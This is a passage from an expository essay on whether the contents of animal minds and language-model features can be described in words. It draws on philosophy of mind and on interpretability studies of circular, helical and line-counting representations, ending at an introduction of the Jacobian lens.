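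Anyone who thinks some content is inexpressible therefore needs to explain why a well-informed outsider would also fail to state it. The strongest reasons concern format, the way a representation is built. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani illustrate format in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* with a photograph and a written description, which differ in format even when they are about the same thing.

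### Scenario content

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke proposes a detailed way to specify nonconceptual content. He holds that a visual experience represents the space around the perceiver, so a theorist can specify its content by saying which ways of filling that space would make the experience correct. He calls this scenario content.

The theorist first chooses an origin and axes fixed to the perceiver's body, such as the centre of the chest and the directions front, left and up. Each point around the perceiver then has a distance and a direction. For each point, the theorist says whether there is a surface there and, if so, which way it faces and what colour and texture it has. A complete set of these answers is one way of filling the space. The scenario is the set $S$ of all the ways that are compatible with the experience being correct. If $w$ is the actual arrangement of surfaces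 around the perceiver, then

$$\text{the experience is correct if and only if } w \in S$$

Suppose a woman sees a door three metres in front of her and can judge its distance to within five centimetres. Her scenario includes arrangements with the door anywhere between 2.95 and 3.05 metres away, and excludes one with the door at 3.20 metres. If her eyesight were sharper, it would include a narrower range of distances. A theorist could specify the same scenario in feet, so the units are part of the description, not of what she sees.

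Scenarios can't distinguish seeing a figure as a square from seeing it as a regular diamond, because the same arrangement of surfaces would make either experience correct. Peacocke therefore added a second layer, protopropositional content, which includes the properties and relations the experience represents, such as symmetry about a particular line. A theorist can state these too.

Scenario content shows that nonconceptual content can be specified exactly, but the specification could be enormous. If a theorist divided the visual field into a million directions and gave six numbers for each (one for distance, two for orientation and three for colour), describing a single way of filling the space would take six million numbers. The scenario contains infinitely many such ways, although the theorist can abbreviate them with ranges like "between 2.95 and 3.05 metres".

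A related approach identifies a content with the set of possible worlds in which it would be true. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, applies this approach to animals whose thoughts no human sentence expresses accurately. The approach doesn't require the animal to have concepts, but it leaves out how the animal thinks of its surroundings. For example, "the triangle has three equal sides" and "the triangle has three equal angles" are true in the same worlds, so the approach gives them the same content, although a person could believe one and doubt the other.

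### What a dog believes about a bone

In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), Stephen Stich argued that people cannot specify what a dog believes. If someone says that a dog believes there is a bone under the ground, the meaning of "bone" depends on much of what people believe about bones. Stich held that the report can specify the dog's belief only if the dog shares many of those beliefs, and that it does not.

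"Bone" draws distinctions that the dog doesn't, but a more general word does not clearly solve the problem. Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, points out that using "food" also attributes too much to the dog, which probably doesn't know that animals must eat to survive. "Food" is also too vague to capture the distinction the dog makes when it prefers bones to vegetables and noodles.

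A distinction that Danón takes from Daniel Dennett makes the case look less hopeless. Expressing a thought means finding words that say the same thing, while describing it means talking about the thought, including how it differs from a human one. An observer could write that the dog groups together things with a certain smell and hardness, expects to be able to gnaw them, remembers where it buried this one, and has no view about where they come from. This description doesn't express the dog's belief, but readers can learn a good deal from it about the belief's content and how the dog is likely to act. Stich's argument therefore shows that ordinary words are too fine in some respects and too coarse in others, and that a better account would be longer. A description is enough for a safety overseer who wants to predict behaviour.

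Good descriptions may still be hard to find. Danón discusses an experiment in which Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played recordings of young vervet monkeys' cries to groups of adult females. The mother of the young monkey usually looked or moved towards the loudspeaker, and the other females often looked at the mother. The other females seemed to recognise a tie between her and her young, but calling it "mother" or even "relative" would imply that they know about birth or blood relations, which they may not. The best available description may be "whatever tie leads the others to look at this female when that infant cries", which is clumsy and mainly describes the evidence.

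### Beck's argument from format

Jacob Beck's *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013) offers a deeper explanation of why these attempts fail. According to Danón, Beck first rejects some simpler explanations. He doubts that scientists just need more time, because forty years of research have taught them much about animal minds without producing sentences that state precisely what animals think. He doesn't think the main obstacle is that animals can't speak, since experiments can reveal preferences and beliefs without language. He also denies that the problem is unfamiliar content. People can learn unfamiliar concepts, as physics students do with "mass", and humans seem to share many basic representations with other species.

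Beck concludes that the obstacle is format. Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, gives a short version of the argument:

1. To translate one sentence into another, a translator has to match words with words.
2. Animals' thoughts have parts, but those parts combine quite differently from words and so don't match them.
3. So nobody can translate animals' thoughts precisely into sentences.

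Beck compares putting nonconceptual content into words to translating the *Mona Lisa*. "A woman smirking slyly" also fits many other smiles. Listing the colour of every pixel would be precise, but Beck objects that such a list gives instructions for reproducing the picture without describing what it depicts. Similarly, a list of the keys to press to retype a newspaper's front page would not be about the news. Beck concludes that "approximations are possible, but precision is not."

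A third option is to describe the woman's face with measurements of the curve of her lips, the height of the corners of her mouth and the shadows around her eyes. This description is about a woman, not pixels, and there is no obvious limit to how precise it could be. Scenario content works the same way. Beck could reply that the measurements still aren't a translation, because few readers could picture the smile from them. This seriously limits how useful the description is, but it doesn't show that words and numbers leave out part of the content. The comparison shows that short descriptions are too coarse and that a detailed description must be about the right thing.

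Danón questions Beck's view that unfamiliar content is not an obstacle to putting it into words. Scholars understand what Aristotle meant by *psyche*, but they often explain it through glosses and footnotes because no modern word matches it. In Dennett's terms, they describe Aristotle's concept without expressing it. Aristotle had the concept, so having a concept doesn't guarantee that others can easily put it into their own words.

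Danón agrees that format causes some of the trouble, but for a different reason. A sentence can suggest that a creature can do more with a thought than it can. If a dog sees that another dog is about to attack, someone might report that it sees the other dog is angry. The word "angry" suggests that the first dog could recognise anger in other creatures, or think that a dog is not angry. But the first dog may be responding only to a particular combination of posture, sound and smell. A description can avoid this mistake by also saying what the dog can't do.

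### Pictures, gauges and maps

Fred Dretske's distinction between analog and digital coding bears on what words can state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a signal carries the information that $s$ is $F$ in digital form if it carries no information about $s$ beyond what follows from $s$ being $F$. Otherwise, it carries the information in analog form. The sentence "There is coffee in the cup" is digital, while a photograph of the cup is analog because it can't show that there is coffee without also showing roughly how much.

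The extra detail may still be expressible in words. Dretske accepted that a complex enough sentence could carry all the information in a picture, so his distinction shows only that a short sentence omits much of it. If a reader needs to know how full the cup is, the writer can add "about two thirds full".

Other philosophers use "analog" for representations that mirror what they represent. Maley's example in *Structural and Analog Representation* is a liquid thermometer, whose column rises with the temperature. On a digital display, by contrast, "74" is just a different pattern from "73". The liquid thermometer is a problem for any argument that content can't be put into words because of its format alone. Its column has no parts that correspond to words, but anyone who knows the scale can say that it represents 74 degrees.

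A defender of Beck could reply that the thermometer is an easy case because it represents only one quantity. Maley's *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* extends the account to photographs, maps and three-dimensional models, which vary in several dimensions at once. The definition of analog representation remains controversial. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022) propose that analog systems use rules that link the structure of a representation to the structure of what it represents. If so, someone who can state the rule and measure the representation can work out its content, though the answer may be a long list of numbers.

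Elisabeth Camp argued in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that a creature could think in a format like a map instead of a sentence. A map of 50 towns represents the distance between every pair, which makes

$$\frac{50 \times 49}{2} = 1{,}225$$

distances. Words can state all of these by giving two coordinates for each town, or 100 numbers. The format makes a difference when something changes. Moving one dot on the map changes 49 distances at once, but someone who keeps a list of distances has to correct 49 entries. Maps also have limits that sentences don't. Danón cites Camp for the point that formats unlike language may have no way to represent "some" or "all". The map format therefore gives no reason to think that words can't state the content. They may state it at greater length, and they don't show how easily a creature could update it.

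Beck's work on the rough sense of number offers a stronger challenge to ordinary words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beck (2012) argued that states representing such magnitudes are nonconceptual because they do not recombine as freely as concepts do. Suppose an animal's estimate of $n$ items varies around $n$ with a standard deviation of $0.15n$. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that it ranks two quantities $m < n$ correctly is

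$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{n-m}{0.15\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For 40 and 50 items this is about 85%, but for 38 and 40 it is only about 60%, not much better than guessing. "40 is fewer than 50" and "38 is fewer than 40" have the same grammatical form, so they don't reveal the difference. "About forty" is also too vague to predict it. The equation states it exactly. Here everyday words are too coarse, but mathematics isn't.

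### Whether the arguments apply to neural networks

The argument from format partly carries over to AI models. An activation contains thousands of numbers, each of which can take many values, and a three-word label loses much of that detail. Unlike people who study dogs, AI researchers can read every number and change it to see what happens. But copying out the numbers would reproduce the state exactly without identifying what it represents, much like listing the pixels of the *Mona Lisa*.

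Labelling features also assumes that each feature works somewhat like a word, contributing the same content wherever it occurs. "Green" means the same in a sentence about a roof and in one about a leaf. Danón contrasts this with a child's drawing, where a triangle can be the roof of a house or the cone of an ice cream, depending on the rest of the picture. If a feature works like the triangle, no single label will be right in every context, though someone could still describe the feature by saying what it contributes in each.

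Single labels can also fail to convey content that is sentence-like. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that SAEs are better at finding concepts than complete propositions. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A list of active features also doesn't show whether the model treats the proposition as a goal or as a belief. Both differences are easy to put into words, so inexpressible content is not why the list is inadequate.

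Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's goals, beliefs and other attitudes over time. An entry for a chess program might be "Goal: win this game". He wants the log to include representations that aren't built like sentences. For a map-like state, it could give a spatial structure or a set of possible worlds. Some propositions may not be expressible in either a human language or the system's own, and Chalmers thinks they may require new notation, which might capture them only imperfectly. Perceptual content such as redness could require a mathematical specification, or perhaps giving the interpreter an experience of red. He doesn't identify any state of a current model that can't be described, and he expects the research to take decades.

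### Whether a network's states have a definite content

All of this assumes that the states have a definite content to describe. Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) explains why this is uncertain. Theories of representation usually require that a state carry information about something and that the system use that information. But suppose a brain state occurs when a frog sees a fly and, occasionally, when the frog sees a bee. If the content is whatever causes the state, the state represents "fly or bee" and can never be inaccurate. Many philosophers therefore appeal to function, meaning what evolution or learning selected the state to do.

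Indeterminacy is a different problem from inexpressibility. If nothing settles whether the frog's state represents flies or small dark moving things, no description can be uniquely correct. But both candidates are easy to state, so a richer vocabulary wouldn't help, though learning more about what the state is for might.

For simple features, researchers can test a proposed content. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that has to choose between "is" and "are", where a single word, "singular" or "plural", can state the content. Researchers can first use a small classifier to check whether the activations carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If removing that information makes the model choose the wrong verb, the model uses it. The most telling test uses the model's mistakes. When the model wrongly writes "are" after a singular subject, the classifier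 should find that the activations encode "plural", and changing them to "singular" should correct the verb. That would be evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject.

A second way to assign content is to look at how a system's states relate to one another. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines theories on which a set of states represents something by mirroring its structure. In a rat's brain, for example, each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and the connections among the cells reflect which locations are near each other.

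Such correspondences are far too easy to find. Take any five neurons and any five cities, and pair them off with a function $f$. For any relation $S$ among the cities, such as "is north of", it is possible to define a relation $R$ among the neurons by

$$R(v_1, v_2) \text{ holds exactly when } S(f(v_1), f(v_2)) \text{ holds}$$

The neurons then mirror the cities, but only because of the definition. There are $5! = 120$ ways to pair them, and the same method would work with five asteroids. If correspondence were enough for representation, the neurons would represent all of these.

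Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. First, the relation among its internal states has to affect its processing. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their colours could correspond to something in the world, but the brain wouldn't respond to them. Second, the system's success at its task has to depend on how well the structures match. Distances in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids, but this wouldn't help the frog.

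Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first condition. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) in which a model turned the name of a country into the name of its capital by adding a direction to its activations. The direction that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing". It had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding it isn't the whole mechanism.

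The second condition is harder to assess. The model may represent facts about capitals, or only which city names people usually write after the words "the capital of". Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict text but fails if its task is to answer truthfully. Williams argues that a model's training determines its task. Training to predict the next token rewards likely text, while later training on human ratings can reward accuracy.

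Even a model that only predicts text might represent real capitals as a step towards its prediction. To test this, Williams suggests changing the activations to match either the facts or the patterns of word use more closely, and seeing which change helps the model more. Countries like Australia would be good test cases, because people mention Sydney more often than Canberra in many contexts. "Capital city" and "the city people usually name as the capital" are both clear descriptions, so the difficulty is choosing between them.

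If structural accounts are right, a description of a single state may still be inadequate. A point on a map represents a place because of its position relative to the other points, and what a feature represents could likewise depend on its relations to other features. A faithful description would then have to cover the whole group of features.

### What the network does with its representations

A label can name the right content and still mislead readers about how the network uses it. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes two styles of computation that make this possible. In content-specific computation, the system has learned what to do with particular contents. For example, a basic image classifier maps some patterns to "train" and others to "cherry", and how it treats the first is little guide to how it should treat the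 second. In non-content-specific computation, the same procedure applies whatever the contents are. The rule for inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" works equally well whether the premises are about trains or cherries.

Shea applies the distinction to patterns of activation spread over many units, not to single neurons. He thinks human concepts are used in both styles of computation and connect them. "Cat" can prompt an immediate association with "mouse", and it can also appear in a general argument about animals. A person who reads the label "cat" may assume the model can both make such associations and reason in this general way.

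Language models seem to use both content-specific habits and general procedures. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" could be a content-specific habit. Millière and Buckner report that a transformer trained on simple computer programs first learned shallow rules that depended on the particular content, then developed a general procedure for tracking the values of variables. Another study they discuss found that language models have a general mechanism for simple logical arguments, but that their knowledge about the world can override it when a conclusion is unbelievable.

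Content can still be put into words when the computation that uses it is content-specific, but a feature's role tends to take longer to describe. A sentence may be enough if one general rule governs how the network uses the feature, whereas a complete account of a feature with a thousand separately learned effects may need a thousand entries, even if each entry is simple.

### A graded scale of describability

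These arguments show that contents differ greatly in what it takes to convey them, but none shows that a content is impossible to describe. The scale below ranks each content by the simplest kind of description that suffices. A description suffices if someone who knows only the description can predict, accurately enough for the purpose at hand, when a state with that content will occur, how strongly, and what will happen if researchers change it.

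| Level | What suffices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short label | Singular or plural; the Gemma feature active only on "state" |
| 2 | A long or technical description | Zero-crossings; what the dog believes about the bone |
| 3 | Only examples or equations | The smile of the *Mona Lisa*; the rough sense of number |
| 4 | Nothing available | No established case |

A feature's level depends on what the overseer needs it for. The earlier feature for angry messages is at level 1 if the overseer only wants to find angry messages, and at level 2 or 3 if the overseer needs to know how angry they are.

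A content's level also depends on what descriptions are available. The smile is at level 3 because a picture conveys it far better than a paragraph of measurements. If people learned a word for exactly that kind of smile, it could move to level 1. A content at level 4 might likewise move once researchers devise a suitable notation, so level 4 doesn't mean that no description could ever exist.

Features that are just noise don't belong on the scale, because there is nothing for a description to get right. The same goes for a state whose content is indeterminate, at least until researchers know more about how the model uses it. To place a feature at level 4, researchers would have to show that improved labels fail, as in the test proposed earlier for noisy features, and that examples and equations fail too.

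## Representations with shape and degree

Some language models represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle, in calendar order. Part of the content is in the points' relative positions, which a label on a single point doesn't convey. Circles and curves like this are the best-measured candidates for content that a short label misses, because researchers can measure the shape, move the model's internal state along it and see what happens to the output.

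### One direction for each thing

Labelling features one at a time makes most sense if everything a model represents has its own direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a single line, so it can vary only in strength. The second is that an activation is a sum of relatively few such representations, just as an SAE's reconstruction is a sum of its active features' directions.

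Good evidence supports a weak version of the hypothesis, that models represent many things as directions. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one example. But an auditor checking a model by reading a complete list of its features needs the strong version to be true, that models represent everything this way. The auditor also needs each feature to be monosemantic, with a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. The strong version doesn't guarantee this, since a model could store everything as directions that nobody can name.

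Critics doubt that a list of monosemantic features could cover everything a network does. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which matches nothing in the program's input or output and makes sense only to someone who knows the procedure. A network might have features like that. It might also follow a rule that it doesn't represent at all. A chess program could store the rule for how knights move, but it would then need another process to apply it. If that process also needed a stored rule, the regress would never end, so at some point the program must act correctly without a stored rule. Daniel Dennett made this argument about minds and called such knowledge tacit. An auditor could describe the resulting behaviour in words, but would find no feature that corresponds to the description.

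Engels and colleagues challenge the first claim, that every representation lies along a line. A representation that takes two numbers may just combine two separate features, so it isn't enough to refute the claim. Latitude and longitude, for example, might vary independently. Dog breeds might need many numbers, but usually only one breed would be active at a time. They call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. A circle is a good candidate because its two coordinates are not independent. On a circle of radius 1, a point's horizontal position $x$ leaves only two possible vertical positions, $\pm\sqrt{1-x^2}$.

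### Seven days on a circle

To find such features, the team grouped the features of GPT-2's SAEs into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions, and scored each cluster by how hard it was to split. Three high-scoring clusters contained the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in a circle. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

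An idealized version shows how much a label leaves out. Give Monday the number $k = 0$, Tuesday $k = 1$ and so on, and put each day on a circle of radius 1 at

$$\mathbf{p}_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

The straight-line distance between two days that are $j$ days apart is

$$2\sin\frac{\pi j}{7}$$

which gives 0.87 for neighbours, 1.56 for days two apart and 1.95 for days three apart. To add two days, turn the circle through two sevenths of a full turn, or about 103 degrees. This takes Monday to Wednesday. It also takes Saturday to Monday, so the end of the week needs no special rule.

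The label "Monday" picks out the point $(1, 0)$, but even all seven labels together omit the distances between the points and the rotation. A model could give each day its own unit vector at right angles to all the others, which would put every pair of days $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. The labels would be the same, but Tuesday would be no closer to Monday than Friday is. The one-line formula for $\mathbf{p}_k$ distinguishes the two arrangements.

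Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They put 49 questions, such as what day is two days from Monday, and 144 similar questions about months to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Mistral answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The team then replaced the model's position on the circle with the ideal position for a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. But having a circle doesn't guarantee the ability, since GPT-2 has one for the days and got only 8 of the 49 questions right.

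### A correct shape and a wrong account of its use

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition rather than by rotating the circle. It treats August as 8, computes $6 + 8 = 14$, and converts 14 to February. When the team copied the part of the activation that carries the result of a month question into a plain addition problem, the model wrote the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and it never wrote a month. The months did form a circle where the model processes the word "August". But the team could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the layer where the model combines the two inputs. That circle appeared only several layers later.

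The difference matters for predicting mistakes. On some questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it often computes the correct sum, 30, but converts it to the wrong month. Someone who thought the model was rotating a circle would have no reason to look for an error in that conversion.

The circle can also suggest content that isn't there. If Monday and Tuesday are points on a ring, the arc between them might represent Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times produced shifts of at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts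 of similar size to those for clock times.

Gupta and colleagues then gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The model's predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the ring.

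As sentences became less definite about which of two days they meant, the activation usually stayed near the angle of one of them and moved towards the centre, so uncertainty didn't fill the arcs between days either. When a sentence was evenly split between two days, the activation was 21–27% closer to the centre than for a definite sentence. The team concludes that the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle, like the spokes of a wheel.

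*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that the curve matters. In this research, a manifold is a curve or surface on which position carries information. The team fitted curves to activations in Llama 3.1 8B and compared the distance between each pair of values with the distance between the model's typical outputs for those values.

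| Concept | Correlation with output, measured along the curve | Correlation with output, measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's outputs through Tuesday and Wednesday, while steering in a straight line made them jump between days that are not neighbours. By the team's measure, steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal behaviour on average than steering in a straight line did.

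The two studies partly conflict, and Gupta and colleagues found a likely reason. Wurgaft and colleagues steered near the end of the network, where the activation is already close to a choice of word. When Gupta and colleagues steered at an early layer, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. This supports the view that the days are separate states in the model, although they acknowledge that part of the pattern comes from the model's output scores for the names of the days. Weekdays are also separate in the world, so the result may not apply to colours or temperatures.

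### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have no natural end, so a single circle would not be enough for them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. They found that each model's activation for a number $a$ is approximately

$$\mathbf{h}(a) = C\left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \ldots\right]$$

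where the sine and cosine terms occur for each of four periods, $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$, and the matrix $C$ fixes where the nine resulting terms lie in the activation. A circle combined with a steady rise is a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix.

In the sum $37 + 25$, for example, 37 lies at 0.7 of a turn on the circle with period 10, the same position as 7 and 47, and 25 lies at 0.5. The angles add up to 1.2 turns, which is the same position as 0.2, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 0.37 and 0.25 of a turn, which add up to 0.62. Together with the straight-line term, this gives the size of the answer, 62.

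To test the formula, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation for that number with the formula's value for the right one. This raised the score for the right answer by 7.21. Using the real activation for the right number raised it by 8.34, and keeping only the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. The formula also has nine terms, so its advantage over the nine directions is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition.

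A label such as "the number 37" leaves out that the model represents 37 as close to 47 in final digit and close to 38 in size. A reader could learn this from a longer description, but would need the formula to predict the exact effect of an intervention.

### A curve that counts characters

The most detailed case is line breaking in text of limited width, where a writer has to start a new line if the next word won't fit. People do this by eye, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku receives text as a series of tokens and cannot see a page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model does it in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model had usually adapted to the width.

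The team found ten features that respond to the number of characters since the last line break, each to its own range. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. When the team moved the activation to a different position in those six dimensions, the model changed where it broke the line. When they removed a set of the curve's main dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse at line breaks but hardly changed elsewhere.

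A straight line through the activations also predicts the count well ($R^2 = 0.985$), so it may seem odd that the model uses a curve. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons. On a line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over an enormous range. The model also has to compare the current count with the width of the line, and the part of a transformer that makes such comparisons multiplies two lists of numbers. If each quantity were a single number, the product would simply grow as either one grew. For two points on a circle at angles $\theta$ and $\phi$, the same operation gives

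$$\cos\theta\cos\phi + \sin\theta\sin\phi = \cos(\theta - \phi)$$

which is largest when the angles match. Claude 3.5 Haiku rotates one curve relative to the other, so that the match comes a few characters before the limit. Several components do this with different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of the space left.

In one example, the model is 42 characters into a 50-character line and the next word is "aluminum". Eight characters are left, but the word needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model breaks the line. The model represents the space left and the length of the next word along directions that are nearly at right angles, so a flat boundary is enough to separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

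This explanation takes several paragraphs of prose, and a little mathematics makes it exact. It could not have served as the label for any of the ten features. The content also has limited precision. A classifier trained to read the count from the activations was typically off by about five characters, so "about 42 characters into the line" describes the content better than "42 characters into the line".

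### How a dictionary cuts up a curve

When a model represents the seven days as points on a circle, SAE training favours seven features that each mark a point over four that jointly describe the plane. An SAE's features can't have negative activity, so describing the plane takes at least three, or four if they point right, up, left and down. With those four, a point at angle $\theta$ adds $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$ to the sparsity penalty, and this sum averages about 1.27 over the seven days. With one feature for each day, the penalty is always 1 and the reconstruction is just as good.

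Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve. It captures the curve if a small, fixed group of features is active all along it, shatters the curve if each feature covers its own stretch, and dilutes the curve if many redundant features overlap. The team trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. To reconstruct a curve as well as they could, the SAEs needed far more features than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that were active on years with the same final digit and others that carried information about the decade.

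The resulting labels tend to be almost identical or to miss what the features track. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters into a line and another from about 45 to 65. If an explainer found the pattern, the two labels would differ only in their numbers, and if it described both as "middle of a line", they would be identical, like the collisions that McCann counted. But it could easily miss the pattern, because the passages share no topic and it would have to count characters to see what they have in common. This seems to happen in practice. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several public models. One Llama feature, for example, is most active about 62 characters into a line. Automatic labels for such features often sounded plausible but missed that they track position.

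Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects these features separately may find no meaning in them or "hallucinate a spurious one". Two dictionaries can also divide the same curve at different points. A feature that doesn't reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary may therefore still belong to an orderly curve, which makes retraining a less useful test for telling structure from noise. Steering with one such feature may push the activation off the curve instead of along it, which could explain some of steering's erratic effects.

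Features that each represent part of a curve can be grouped to recover the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of features that tend to be active together, or that rarely are, and recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias. Comparing the features' directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked less well, because features for different parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the regrouping unreliable, because some features belong to several things at once.

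### Relations that a list leaves out

Even a perfect set of labels can omit how the features fit together, as in Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine a model that represents a scene by adding a direction for a duck, $\mathbf{x}$, to a direction for a capybara, $\mathbf{y}$. Since

$$\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{y} = \mathbf{y} + \mathbf{x}$$

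the sum is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara is sitting on the duck. They compare this to a bag, which holds its contents in no order.

A network that represents such relations must use more than a plain sum. One possibility is to transform each item according to its role before adding:

$$\mathbf{r} = A\mathbf{x} + B\mathbf{y}$$

If the matrices $A$ and $B$ differ, swapping the duck and the capybara changes the result. Another part of the network can check what is on top by comparing $\mathbf{r}$ with $A\mathbf{v}$ for each known direction $\mathbf{v}$.

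Wattenberg and Viégas show that an SAE given activations like these would probably learn one feature for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath, because the two have different directions. They call such duplicates echo features. For a model with $m$ concepts and two roles, the dictionary could contain $2m$ features. An explainer that looked for what the passages had in common might label both duck features "duck" and leave out the role, which is the only difference between them.

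The duplicates could also make steering harder. Suppose one feature represents toxicity in the current word and its echo represents toxicity in the previous word. Either might detect toxic text well, but they could affect the next word differently, and the best combination for steering might differ from the best one for detection.

A model might also record relations with tags. To represent that Ana lives in Paris and Ben in Rome, it could attach one arbitrary tag to "Ana" and "Paris" and another to "Ben" and "Rome". A tag would mean only that two items belong together. The passages that activate it might have no topic in common, so an expert could easily mistake it for noise. Wattenberg and Viégas present most of these mechanisms as possibilities, and it is not clear how much real models rely on them. All of them are easy to explain in words once somebody knows how they work.

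### What a shape without a description would look like

Short labels can't capture the circles, the helix or the counting curve, but researchers have described them all in mathematics and prose. These shapes belong on the second or third level of the scale of describability, depending on how much precision the reader needs. However, the researchers already knew that they were looking for days, numbers or character counts, so they could sort the activations by that variable and see the curve. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this is much harder for complex concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

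An equation for the shape would not be enough, because someone still has to say what the positions represent. Without the names of the days, the formula for the circle would fit the seven notes of a musical scale equally well, just as Williams's five neurons would match five cities or five asteroids. Description might therefore fail for a shape that recurs across dictionaries and has an exact equation, if moving along it changes the output in a regular way but nothing that anyone can name varies along it.

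The search by Engels and colleagues may contain candidates. Of their 1,000 clusters, eight scored higher than any of the three circles, and the team is unsure whether it failed to interpret some of the high-scoring ones. But an unnamed shape may just be one that no one has recognized yet. The method that Bhalla and colleagues used to regroup features also found a curve that nobody had been looking for. When they examined it, they found that it represented the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts.

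The test proposed earlier for noisy features looks for a measurable remainder that improved descriptions fail to reduce, which is a better sign than the lack of a name. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a remainder when they tried the helix on other tasks. When GPT-J had to multiply a number by 1.5, the real activation raised the score for the right answer by 7.86, the nine-direction summary by 6.65, and the helix by only 5.16. The activation must contain something useful for multiplication that the helix leaves out.

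This doesn't show that the missing part is inexpressible, since the formula may only lack a term. The missing part would be a candidate for the last level of the scale only if richer formulas also failed to capture it and it passed the rest of that test.

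## What a model can say about its own internal states

Anyone can ask a language model what it is thinking of, but the answer tells us little about its internal states if the model makes it up without drawing on them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the internal states that a model is disposed to put into words, and tested whether its reports and reasoning depend on them. The team works at Anthropic and ran most of its experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

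### From an activation to a list of words

The team's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation affects what the model goes on to say. Suppose researchers add a small push $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the activation $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ for token $t$. The push passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activation for that token and for every later token $t'$. If the push is small enough, the change is roughly proportional to it:

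$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the final activation responds to each number in the earlier one.

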